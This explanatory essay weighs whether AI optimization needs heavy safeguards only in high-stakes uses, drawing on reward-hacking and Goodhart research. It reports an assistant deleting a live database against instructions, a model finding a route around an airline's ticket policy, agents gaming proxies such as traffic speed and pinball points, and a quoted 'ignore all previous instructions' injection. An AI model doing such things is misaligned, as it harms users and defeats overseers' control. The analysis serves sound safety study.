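# Deciding where AI can be optimized without heavy safeguards

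## The proposal and the terms it uses

Optimization is the search for whatever scores best on some measure. An engineer who tries a hundred software settings and keeps the fastest is optimizing. A company that trains a language model to write adverts and rewards it for clicks is optimizing too. AI systems have become very good at this, and the people who deploy them have to decide how heavily to safeguard them. Safeguards take time and money and often reduce performance. One proposal is therefore to keep heavy safeguards for uses where failure would be grave, such as running a power grid, and to let systems optimize as hard as they can everywhere else.

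### Why the target is nearly always a proxy

Developers can train a system only toward a measurable target, and what people want is seldom measurable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, explains that people's real preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and that no simple formula captures a quality such as truthfulness. Developers therefore train on a proxy, a measurable target that stands in for what people want. For language models, the proxy is usually a prediction of how human raters would score an answer, another AI model's verdict, or an automatic check such as a software test. Each of these leaves something out, and a flawed checker, for example, can give a fabricated proof the same mark as a valid one.

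Here r\*(x, y) is the true worth of an output y in response to a request x, and r̃(x, y) is the score that the proxy assigns. In the survey's terms, a reward is misspecified when r̃ does not rank the outputs in the same order as r\*. A proxy that scores every output ten points too high does no damage, because the best output still comes first. A proxy can do damage only if it gives the worse of two outputs the higher score, and a system that searches hard may find such cases. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

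Advertising shows how one proxy can stand in for another. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model at Meta to write adverts that people click. They say in a footnote that clicks are a proxy, since advertisers want purchases, but purchases are too rare to give a steady signal. A newer system, *RELATE* (2026), includes the rate of conversions, such as purchases, in its reward, along with the quality and variety of the text. Conversions are closer to the goal but still a proxy, because a sale does not show whether the buyer was glad of it a month later.

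### How hard to push, and how much to check

A safeguard is anything that limits or checks a system but has some drawback. Some safeguards limit the search. Meta's researchers, for example, penalized their model for drifting far from its starting version. Other safeguards are filters. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes classifiers that screen incoming messages for attempts to hijack a support agent, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions and refund $1,000. The same guide recommends human approval before an agent authorizes a large refund. Isolation means keeping a system away from anything it could damage, for example by giving a coding agent a copy of a database to work on. Such damage has happened. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live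 database against explicit instructions. Testing before release is also a safeguard. For example, engineers can run a new version of a program and compare its behavior with the old one's before customers get it.

These measures act on two settings. A cap on search lowers the optimization pressure, which is how strongly training or search selects for high scores on the proxy. Filters, approval, isolation and testing catch or contain the outputs without changing that pressure. The proposal would relax both settings at once in low-stakes uses, though either could be relaxed without the other.

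Each is easy to see in compiler tuning. A compiler turns the code people write into instructions a processor runs, and a modern one offers more than a hundred optional transformations that may speed up the result. The standard high-speed setting, -O3, applies a fixed sequence of them. In *AutoPass*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for better sequences. For comparison, they ran an existing automatic tuner, OpenTuner, on 31 test programs on an Intel processor. OpenTuner had three attempts per program, with no further check. The tuned programs ran on average at 0.991 times their -O3 speed, and 12 of the 31 got slower.

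Two changes improved on that. A budget of 500 attempts raised the average to 1.057, though 8 programs still got slower. A budget of three attempts with a rollback rule, which restores the standard setting whenever the tuned version measures slower, gave 1.035 and by construction left no program slower. The check alone therefore delivered about two-thirds of the gain from 497 extra attempts. Safeguards do not always reduce performance. This one improved it because it measured speed, as the proxy did. A check on something the proxy leaves out will more often lower the score.

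Meta's advert model has the same two settings. During training, the model maximized the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − α · length(y)

where r is the predicted appeal of the text to clickers, KL measures how far the trained model π has moved from its starting version π_ref, and the last term discourages long-winded adverts, which the model otherwise tended to write. A smaller β means a harder push. Quite separately, no text reached Facebook's users until the advertiser had picked it from a list of suggestions. Meta could have lowered β and kept the advertiser's veto, or kept β and let the texts run unseen. An argument for doing one of these is not yet an argument for the other, and "push hard but keep checking" is an option that talk of constrained and unconstrained systems tends to hide.

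"Unconstrained" optimization here means pushing a system toward a measured target with no special limit on effort or method beyond ordinary law and engineering practice. Those ordinary limits still matter. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable in February 2024 for a discount that its chatbot had made up. The chatbot had told a bereaved customer that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim money back within 90 days. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. New rules are still being added. Under a California law described in PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), businesses must, from January 1, 2027, try to connect a chatbot's customer to a person within 15 minutes or else call back.

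Ordinary engineering practice also sets a minimum level of safeguards. OpenAI's guide tells developers to combine its safeguards with authentication, access controls and standard software security, which a careful company would want for any program. A compiler tuner that rolls back bad settings still counts as unconstrained in this sense, because competent engineers would include rollback with or without AI. "Unconstrained" describes the less restricted end of a scale, and people can disagree about where ordinary practice ends and special caution begins.

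### Four deployments

Stakes are how much harm a failure could cause, taking into account how hard that harm is to reverse. The four deployments below go from low to high stakes, and the middle two are harder to classify.

**Compiler settings.** The proxy is running time on a set of test programs. With rollback in place, the system that Li and colleagues built achieved modest gains, making programs 4.3% faster on average on the Intel machine and 11.7% faster on a small ARM computer. The usual failure is a slower program, which does little harm and takes one command to undo. A worse failure is a fast program that gives wrong answers, because running time doesn't measure correctness. *Options That Control Optimization*, in the manual for the widely used compiler GCC, warns that the -Ofast setting disregards strict standards compliance and applies optimizations that are not valid for every correct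 program. In the blog post *-Ofast and -ffast-math non-local effects*, the programmer trofi shows that a library built with fast arithmetic changed the output of a program compiled at an ordinary setting. Li and colleagues guard against some of this by allowing only transformations from the standard list and rejecting any candidate that fails verification.

**Adverts.** The proxy is the share of viewers who click. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers, Jiang and colleagues found that those given the click-trained model had a click rate 6.7% higher than those given a model trained to imitate good adverts (roughly 3.3% against 3.1%). No single advert matters much, and an advertiser can withdraw a bad one in minutes. The model fails if its text draws clicks without serving anyone, for example by overstating a claim or making every advert in a feed sound alike. The researchers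 acknowledge that their reward did not account for creativity, an advertiser's instructions about tone, or variety across the platform.

**A support agent that can issue refunds.** AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) advertises an agent already on the market that can look up an order, process a refund and update the customer's record without human intervention. Jiang and colleagues suggest training support agents on resolution rates and satisfaction scores. Both are proxies, since giving a customer an undeserved refund can raise them. An agent could therefore refund the wrong people. Less obviously, it could reach the right result but break policy, for example by processing a legitimate return without asking the customer to confirm it. *CXBench* (2026), a test of support agents in regulated industries, grades procedure separately from outcome for this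 reason.

It can be hard to say whether an agent has failed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the announcement of a model released in November 2025, describes a test in which the model acted as an airline's agent. The airline's policy forbade changes to the cheapest class of ticket, so refusing was the correct response on the test. The model noticed that the policy allowed upgrades to a better cabin, where tickets could be changed, so it proposed upgrading the ticket and then changing the flight. The test marked this as a failure. Anthropic called the solution legitimate and insightful, but granted that in other contexts a clever path around an intended limit could count as reward hacking. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on the model's safety documentation, quotes Anthropic's finding that the behavior disappeared once the policy stated that it was also meant to rule out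 indirect changes. Whether the model's actions were good service or gaming the rules depended on the airline's intention, which the original policy had not recorded.

**Grid dispatch.** Every few minutes, the operator of a regional grid decides how much power each plant should produce so that supply matches demand. The usual proxy is the total cost of generation, within limits on what plants and transmission lines can carry. A system that optimized hard for low cost might keep thin reserves or load a line close to its limit. This would cause no harm on most days, but if a large plant failed, the lines around it could overload and a region could lose power, including its hospitals and water pumps. Restarting the grid would not undo the harm done during the outage.

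An average score is nearly useless for this kind of risk. A dispatcher that saves money on 364 days of the year and blacks out a region on the last may still have an excellent average cost. Rabanser and colleagues argue that, for AI agents in general, an average success rate does not distinguish a formatting slip from a deleted file, so they keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score and treat them as a hard limit. They contrast this with aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

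### Three positions

Some people would apply the same safeguards to every use of AI. Then nobody would have to judge the stakes in advance, but the safeguards would burden compiler tuning as much as power grid dispatch.

Others would set safeguards according to use, as the European Union's AI Act does with its risk tiers. A tier is a class of uses or models that requires the same safeguards. The proposal to optimize freely in low-stakes uses is a bold version of this position because it would require very little in the bottom tier.

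A third camp would sort by the model's capability, so that safeguards depend on what a system could do rather than what a customer bought it for. Their argument is based on general-purpose models, which are single trained models that many products use for different tasks. The same model may write adverts and issue refunds, for example.

Which position is right depends on the answers to three questions.

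A use of AI is low-stakes, roughly, if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much, because errors are small and people can correct them before they add up. People may not always be able to recognize such uses in advance. If companies and regulators often mistake a high-stakes use for a low-stakes one, an error called under-classification, light rules will end up covering some of the uses that most need heavy ones.

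Leakage is an effect of optimization in one domain that appears in another. The library that altered another program's output is a small example. Leakage can also happen through the model itself, if training on one task changes how it behaves on others. When leakage is large, sorting by use fails even if every label is correct.

A tier that was right for last year's model may be wrong for this year's if greater capability can move a task from low stakes to high while its description stays the same. For example, "support agent" describes both a system that can only follow a script and one that can find a route through the policy that its writers never thought of.

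## When pushing hard on an imperfect measure does harm

Optimizing hard for a proxy often does no harm, though all three positions assume that it can. Pushing harder on a flawed measure can give people more of what they want, gain them nothing, or leave them worse off than if nobody had optimized at all. The outcome depends mostly on what kind of errors the measure has.

People usually call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The warning is fair, but telling a harmless case from a disastrous one also requires a little probability.

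### Value plus error

Write the proxy score of an output as

U = V + X

where V is the output's true value and X is the error in the score. (In the notation of the previous section, U is r̃ and V is r\*.) The equation assumes nothing, because X is just whatever separates U from V. The assumptions come in with the probabilities. Suppose that V and X are independent and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviations σV and σX. A system produces a great many outputs and keeps one that scores t. How good is it, on average?

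If the output has value v, the error must have supplied the other t − v points. The probability of that combination is proportional to

exp(−v²/2σV²) · exp(−(t − v)²/2σX²)

As a function of v, this is another bell curve. Its peak, which is also its mean, lies where v/σV² = (t − v)/σX². Solving for v gives

E[V given U = t] = t · σV² / (σV² + σX²)

If σV = 1 and σX = 2, and the system finds an output that scores 10, its true value is on average 10 × 1/(1 + 4) = 2, and the other 8 points are error. A value of 2 is still good, since only about one output in 44 reaches it. The average true value is proportional to the score t, so a score of 20 would bring an average value of 4. Under these assumptions, pushing harder always helps, but it wastes a lot of effort. About one output in 250,000 scores 10 or more, and a system that could pick the best one in 250,000 by true value would get about 4.5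 instead of 2.

### Why the tails matter

The good result depends on the error X following a bell curve, which falls off steeply. Very high values of X are so rare that a high score is more likely to come from a good output with some error in its favor than from a mediocre output with an extremely large one.

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In symbols, e^(sx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every s > 0. Financial returns are the usual example. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, usually one of them is extreme and the other is ordinary.

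Suppose V is distributed as before, but the chance that X exceeds x is 1/x³ for x above 1. V alone reaches 10 in fewer than one in 10²³ outputs, while X reaches 10 in one in a thousand. An output that scores 10 or more therefore almost certainly does so because of a large error. The average V is about 0.3 among outputs that score at least 10, and about 0.03 among those that score at least 100. Mild selection raises the average V, but harder selection lowers it again, toward the average for unselected outputs.

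Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved the general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If V and X are independent, and X has a heavy tail that sufficiently outweighs V's, the expected V among outputs scoring above t approaches its average without selection as t grows. If X instead has a sufficiently light tail, and V has no upper limit, the expected V grows without limit. Despite the paper's title, nobody in this model ends up worse off than before, apart from the wasted effort, so harm in the ordinary sense must come from something the model leaves out.

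### A penalty for straying does not always help

Developers don't usually train a language model by setting a bar. They raise the average score minus a penalty for distance from the starting model, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence that appeared in Meta's advert formula:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model produces output y, and π(y) is the trained model's probability. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical, and grows as the trained model puts more probability on outputs that the starting model rarely produced. The hope is that the proxy remains reliable as long as the trained model stays close to the starting model.

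Limiting KL divergence from the starting model can fail completely as a safeguard when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues show that some models then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small divergence. If true value is light-tailed, these models are in the limit no better than the starting one. They behave almost exactly like the starting model but give a tiny probability to outputs with enormous scores. For example, if the starting model scores above x with probability 1/x³, it scores above a million with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average score, but the divergence is only about 10⁻⁵ × log(10¹³), or 0.0003. If scores followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

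A model like that would be hard to catch by testing, since it would behave like its harmless predecessor 99,999 times in 100,000. But the theorem shows only that such models exist, and training may never find one. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely both grow, so real gains remain possible. They also point out that the problem can't occur if the score has a fixed maximum. If developers cap the reward of a stock-trading agent, though, the agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

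Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using two open models of the time with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of text sequences, some random and some written by a chat model, then searched for sequences with extremely high scores. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. The search found nothing worth exploiting. Using its best sequence 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. This is decent evidence that those two models have light tails, but weaker evidence about other targets, such as profit, where extreme values come from the world and no reward model smooths them out.

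### When the error depends on the value

The theory so far predicts that harder optimization should keep helping if reward models have light-tailed errors, but experiments had already shown that it can stop helping. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller models to imitate it, and optimized against the smaller models. The gold score first rose, roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, and then stalled or fell. Researchers call the decline overoptimization.

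The problem is probably the assumption of independence, which means that the judge is as likely to overrate an excellent answer as a terrible one. That is hard to believe of any judge. A persuasive but fraudulent answer gets a high score because the judge can't detect what is wrong with it. Wang and colleagues add that strong optimization pushes a model toward kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality can dominate the score.

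*Catastrophic Goodhart* acknowledges that independence seems to fail in practice, and gives a counterexample. Let V be normal with standard deviation 1, as before. If V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with standard deviation 2. If V lies outside that range, the error is zero. Although this proxy, unlike the original, scores the very best outputs without error, an output that scores 10 is now almost certainly a mediocre one with a large error, because a V of 10 is much rarer than an error that large. The average V at that score is about 0.6, compared with 2 in the independent model, and further selection cannot raise it above 1. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but it is 1, because a V near 1 needs the smallest error to reach a high score. The conclusion is the same.) Hard selection therefore worked in the independent case partly because the proxy overrated excellent outputs as much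 as mediocre ones, which is a fragile condition to rely on.

### Overoptimization in recent models

The same rise and fall still happens with better models. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI safety research, and a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories. In both cases, a stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, and the model being trained also served as the proxy grader. The stand-in expert's scores for the trained models' work rose at first, then began to fall within a few hundred training steps.

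Ye and Benton measured how much of the possible improvement this captured, taking direct training on the expert's scores as the maximum. When training stopped at the peak, Haiku got 39% of an 18-point gain and Qwen got 8% of a 39-point gain. Stopping there is hard because the turning point varied a good deal from run to run, so a developer can't fix the number of steps in advance. The researchers also found the damage difficult to reverse. Training on the expert's scores eventually caused problems too, as the outputs lost their variety and the researchers had to stop the training by hand.

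Updating the proxy worked much better. When the researchers repeatedly retrained the grader on the expert's written assessments of the model's latest work, Haiku reached the full gain with a tenth as many expert gradings as direct training used. Qwen reached about 80% of the gain with as little as a twentieth. A grader that learned only from the expert's scores, without the reasons, worked less well. So developers can address overoptimization by updating the measure throughout training, as well as by optimizing less hard.

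How hard a push can a given proxy take? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, related this to M, the number of comparisons between answers in the proxy's training data. In their model, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model. While K is below log M, more optimization can buy more value. Beyond that point the data cannot support a larger gain, and further optimization risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

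Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The proxies learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each question. The peak gain closely followed √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only about 40%. The experiment selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model, and the "true" reward came from the gold model rather than from people. The numbers may well differ in other settings, but a little more data is unlikely to make a proxy safe to optimize without limit.

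### What the target leaves out

Overoptimization is easier to understand when the proxy omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of these four amounts. Attention is finite, so their squares can add up to at most 100.

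Suppose the platform starts with an even split, so each of the four amounts is 5 and true value is 20. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement quality. The system does this best by raising each of those two to about 7.1 and letting the other two fall to zero. Measured performance rises from 10 to 14.1, while true value falls from 20 to 14.1.

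This harm can occur without a bug or a malicious system. As long as diversity is above its minimum, the system can raise its score by shifting a little attention from diversity to revenue. So when the optimization converges, every omitted quality must be at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for any number of qualities, provided that people want more of each and that increasing any one uses up some of the shared budget. They also show when the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, extreme states of the world must be either impossible or, as with diminishing returns, undesirable, and at least one omitted quality must be able to fall far enough.

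The second of these conditions matters a great deal for the proposal. On the platform, the omitted qualities could not fall below zero, and the total loss was about 6. If well-being could have fallen to −1,000, the same argument would allow a much worse result. The system may neglect these qualities equally in both cases, but the possible loss depends on how far they can fall.

The theorem matters less when there is room to improve on several goals at once. A badly organized warehouse can become both faster and safer, so pushing for speed doesn't reduce safety until the easy improvements run out. This may be why so many proxies work well at first.

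A target can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a highly valued final goal through an intermediate one, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the target includes even a modest reward for being at the intermediate goal, the agent earns a higher average reward by staying there forever. A support agent rewarded for keeping customers engaged, on the theory that engaged customers get their problems solved, would have a similar reason never to finish a conversation.

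Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted qualities fixed while the system improves the rest. This works in their model but is hard to do when the list of omitted qualities is long and partly unknown. The second is to revise the target at regular intervals, each time naming the qualities that matter most then. This guarantees improvement as long as the system doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. Ye and Benton's refreshed graders are a similar approach used in practice. Regular revision can't prevent a loss that is complete before the next revision.

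Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective in a complex environment brings about a catastrophe, while simple or even random behavior is safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also produces something valuable, but that amount still has to be found.

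### Putting a number on the risk

One approach is to ask how well the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary conditions, and then to limit how far the system may stray from those conditions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which proxy and true reward have a correlation r. They prove that for any other policy

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

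with both gains in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of π/π₀ − 1 over what the new policy does, where π/π₀ is how many times likelier each situation and action has become.

Say the correlation is 0.9 and the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.63 standard deviations. If the policy diverges further to get the same proxy gain, so that χ² is 9, the true reward may fall by as much as 0.34 standard deviations.

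The chi-squared divergence works where KL failed because it uses the ratio itself, while KL uses only the ratio's logarithm. The model described earlier, which put one chance in 100,000 on outputs that had a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, had a KL divergence of 0.0003. Its chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, so any sensible penalty would rule out the model.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tried this in simulations. In one, a few self-driving cars had to ease highway traffic, and average speed was the proxy for short commutes. The cars learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved quickly while drivers stuck on the ramps never got to work. In another, a system gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and its proxy put too much weight on the drug's cost. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

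| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |

With no penalty, every system did much worse than its base policy. With the penalty, every one did better, and in two cases came close to training on the true goal. These are the results at the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward. A developer who doesn't know it must estimate r and hope. (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.)

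In the insulin task, limiting each action was not enough, because giving slightly less insulin every time looks harmless at each step but still takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalties that compared where the patients ended up worked better.

### Choosing among the good ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another way to limit how hard a system optimizes a proxy, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. Her system, which she called a quantilizer, starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those competent employees take. It ranks the actions by proxy score and chooses at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the employees, and as q approaches zero it approaches always choosing the highest-scoring action they might take.

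Its guarantee takes two lines to prove. Let p(a) be the ordinary probability of action a. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up what remains by 1/q, so it never chooses an action with probability above p(a)/q. Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be a cost that the proxy misses. Then

expected cost = Σ (quantilizer's probability of a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a) · c(a)

and the last sum is the ordinary expected cost. Nobody has to know what the cost is, or where the proxy goes wrong. For q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks from the top 1% of ordinary actions and costs on average at most 100 times as much as an ordinary action. If employees' unnoticed mistakes cost five cents per decision, the quantilizer's cost at most five dollars.

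Whether a factor of 100 is tolerable depends on the risk it multiplies. Suppose each decision by a human grid dispatcher has a one in ten million chance of causing a regional blackout. At one decision every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, the dispatcher would cause roughly one blackout a century. The bound for q = 0.01 would permit about one a year. That is the limit if each blackout results from a single decision. If the harm comes from two decisions combined, and the system quantilizes each separately, the factor becomes 10,000. MIRI lists repeated decisions among the method's weaknesses, along with its heavy dependence on the choice of ordinary actions.

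*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization on three simple games, using recordings of human play. In all three, a system that maximized the proxy did badly on the real objective. One such system trapped a pinball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely. The quantilizers beat the maximizers in every game, but there was only one game where any of them clearly beat plain imitation of the human players. In the other two, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

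Carey's theory is more useful here than the games because it includes a case where quantilizing, the cautious middle course, is the wrong choice. Suppose the part of performance that the proxy misses can never lower overall performance by more than c, and lowers it by at most k on average when people do the job. Maximizing the proxy then guarantees performance of at least the highest possible proxy score minus c, while imitating people guarantees at least their average proxy score minus k. No strategy can guarantee more than the better of these two, and quantilizing guarantees less. So if c is small enough compared with the gain in proxy score, full optimization is the right choice even for someone who assumes the worst. This is about as close as this literature comes to proving the proposal, but the argument depends entirely on knowing c.

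### When a hard push is safe

Pushing hard on a measure does no harm, then, if the measure is the goal itself. Few measures are, though a computer check of a mathematical proof comes close when people want only a valid proof. Otherwise, three conditions need to hold: the errors have light tails, the target includes everything people value, and the worst possible loss is limited to one people can tolerate. Light tails protect the gain only if the errors are also roughly independent of true value, which they seldom are. The limit on losses is therefore the most dependable of the three conditions, although it only keeps a failure tolerable and can't make optimization worthwhile.

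Compiler tuning does well on nearly every criterion. Running time is most of what the user wants, and it can't fall below zero, so no measurement error can produce an unlimited score. The important thing it leaves out is correctness, which the restrictions Li and colleagues put on their tuner largely protect. The test programs may still not resemble the real workload, but that usually does little harm. Without a correctness check, the worst loss depends on who relies on the program's answers, and the compiler has no information about that.

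Click rates leave out the honesty and variety of adverts. A reader's attention is a limited, shared resource of the kind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, so optimizing harder for clicks should reduce both qualities. Extreme values are not a major concern for a single advert, because its click rate can't exceed 100%. The case for optimizing adverts hard therefore rests on how little harm one bad advert can do, and it holds only while the losses stay separate and small.

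Customer satisfaction scores leave out the company's money, so a support agent trained on them can raise its score by giving that money away. For refunds, at least, the company can set the worst loss itself. Suppose that hard optimization adds $5 of measured value per conversation over what human staff achieve, and that staff lose an average of $1 per conversation through mistakes the measure misses. By Carey's criterion, the company should optimize fully if the worst loss per conversation is below $6, and imitate its staff if it is higher. This criterion is very pessimistic, because it supposes that every conversation could go as badly as possible. But it explains why a refund cap is such a useful safeguard, since with a cap the company knows the most it can lose on refunds. The cap doesn't limit other losses, such as those from a false promise that a court later enforces.

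Grid dispatch fails all of the conditions if the system only minimizes cost. Reserve capacity costs money, so keeping more of it conflicts with minimizing cost. Blackouts are rare but severe, which gives the error a heavy tail, and operators can't cap the loss after one happens. Engineers can require the optimizer to keep a minimum reserve, but it may then cut something else they forgot to protect.

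These verdicts assume that each system affects only its own task. If learning to game one score makes a model more likely to game others, training that does little harm on one task can still cause large losses on others.

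## The case for concentrating safeguards on high-consequence uses

The proposal rests on two claims. The first is that people can let a system learn from its mistakes when each mistake is small. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped pioneer the training of models from human feedback, has made the most careful argument for this claim. The second is that safeguards do so much more good in high-stakes uses that identifying those uses is worth the effort. This claim depends mostly on how burdensome the safeguards are.

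### When only the average matters

In a low-stakes situation, as Christiano defines it, only a system's average behavior matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. His formal version uses three quantities:

- ρ (rho) is the most that one decision can cost.
- k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining on any given result takes effect.
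- T is the total number of decisions.

ρ is the largest difference in value between the best and worst outputs the system could give at any one moment, assuming it behaves well afterward. For example, deleting the only copy of a customer database loses the database's full value, however well the system behaves later.

Christiano's goal is a system whose total result falls short of a well-behaved system's by no more than about

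ρ · k · √T

The square root comes from the theory of online learning. Suppose the system adjusts itself after every decision, with step size η, and starts at a distance D from the well-behaved version. Small steps leave it wrong for a long time, while large ones make it overreact to each result. In the simplest case its total loss is at most

D²/2η + ηρ²T/2

The best step size is D/(ρ√T), which gives a total of Dρ√T. If results arrive late, the system can repeat a mistake up to k times before correcting it, which explains the factor k. The examples below set D to 1.

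If a support agent handles 10 million conversations and each can cost the company at most €5, the worst possible total loss is €50 million. With k = 100, the bound is about €1.6 million, or 16 cents per conversation. With k = 10,000, it is about €158 million, more than three times the worst possible loss, so the bound adds no information. In general, the bound ρk√T is smaller than the worst case ρT only when k is below √T, which here is about 3,160.

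That is a demanding condition. If the 10 million conversations take a year, 100 of them pass in about five minutes and 10,000 in about nine hours, and few companies retrain a model that often. But the bound can be tightened, so slow retraining weakens the guarantee without necessarily destroying it. In the simplest case, a company could rotate among k copies of the system, so that each copy receives the outcome of its last decision before making another. Each copy makes T/k decisions and loses at most about ρ√(T/k), so together they lose at most about ρ√(kT). With weekly retraining, k is about 192,000 and this comes to €7 million.

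For a fixed k, the loss per decision shrinks toward zero as T grows, which is why average performance is enough. The developer doesn't have to foresee every unusual request. When customers start asking about something new, the agent may answer badly for a while, but each bad answer does little harm and retraining corrects the pattern. On a power grid, however, the first bad decision may cause a blackout, so engineers have to prevent it. Testing before release and human approval largely serve to prevent a first failure, which matters little to a company that can tolerate thousands of failures.

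The argument has gaps, most of which Christiano acknowledges. The proof requires a convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have. He expects them to behave similarly in practice but would change his mind if experiments showed otherwise. He also introduced the low-stakes assumption to isolate the research problem of finding a good objective, and did not expect the assumption to hold in the real world.

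A larger problem for the proposal is that the proof assumes a perfect measure of each decision's value. Low stakes protect a company from surprises, but not from errors in that measure. Suppose the agent's satisfaction score can misjudge the difference between two replies by 50 cents. Retraining doesn't shrink this error, because the system learns it too. Over 10 million conversations, the error could cost €5 million, about three times the €1.6 million that slow learning could cost at k = 100.

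Christiano also warns that a world of low-stakes decisions can still be dangerous. He imagines a society with so many checks that any big change takes thousands of days of tiny steps. AI could do great damage even there if people did not understand the steps, because the situation could get worse a little at a time. In informal notes on Christiano's work, awestover gives an example that is harder to classify. A catastrophe has 100 preconditions, and meeting any one of them is harmless in itself. By Christiano's measure, the first 99 decisions do no harm, since a system that behaved well from then on would never complete the set, but the hundredth causes the catastrophe. So ρ is enormous and the use is high-stakes, even though nearly every decision in it looks trivial.

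Stakes also depend on the safeguards already in place. The support agent's ρ is €5 only because a refund cap prevents larger payouts. If a company removed the cap because it considered the use low-stakes, the use would become high-stakes.

### A rule for placing safeguards

Suppose a failure would cause a loss L and has probability p over a year, and a safeguard would prevent a share f of such failures. Adding the safeguard is worthwhile if

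f · p · L > c

where c is its yearly cost, including any performance it sacrifices. The table applies this rule to a safeguard that prevents half of all failures and costs €200,000 a year. The probabilities and losses are illustrative.

| Use | p | L | f · p · L | Worth €200,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler tuning | 0.1 | €20,000 | €1,000 | No |
| Adverts | 0.2 | €100,000 | €10,000 | No |
| Support agent, no refund cap | 0.05 | €10 million | €250,000 | Yes |
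| Support agent, refund cap | 0.05 | €1 million | €25,000 | No |
| Grid dispatch | 0.001 | €2 billion | €1 million | Yes |

Failure is 100 times more likely in compiler tuning than in grid dispatch, but the safeguard prevents 1,000 times as much expected loss in grid dispatch. The support agent needs the safeguard only if the company hasn't already capped refunds, which is cheaper.

The rule also shows when to stop adding safeguards. If each additional safeguard on the grid independently catches half of the failures that get past the earlier ones, the second is worth €500,000, the third €250,000 and the fourth €125,000. The first three pass the rule and the fourth fails, so the grid operator should buy three of these safeguards before anyone buys one for compiler tuning.

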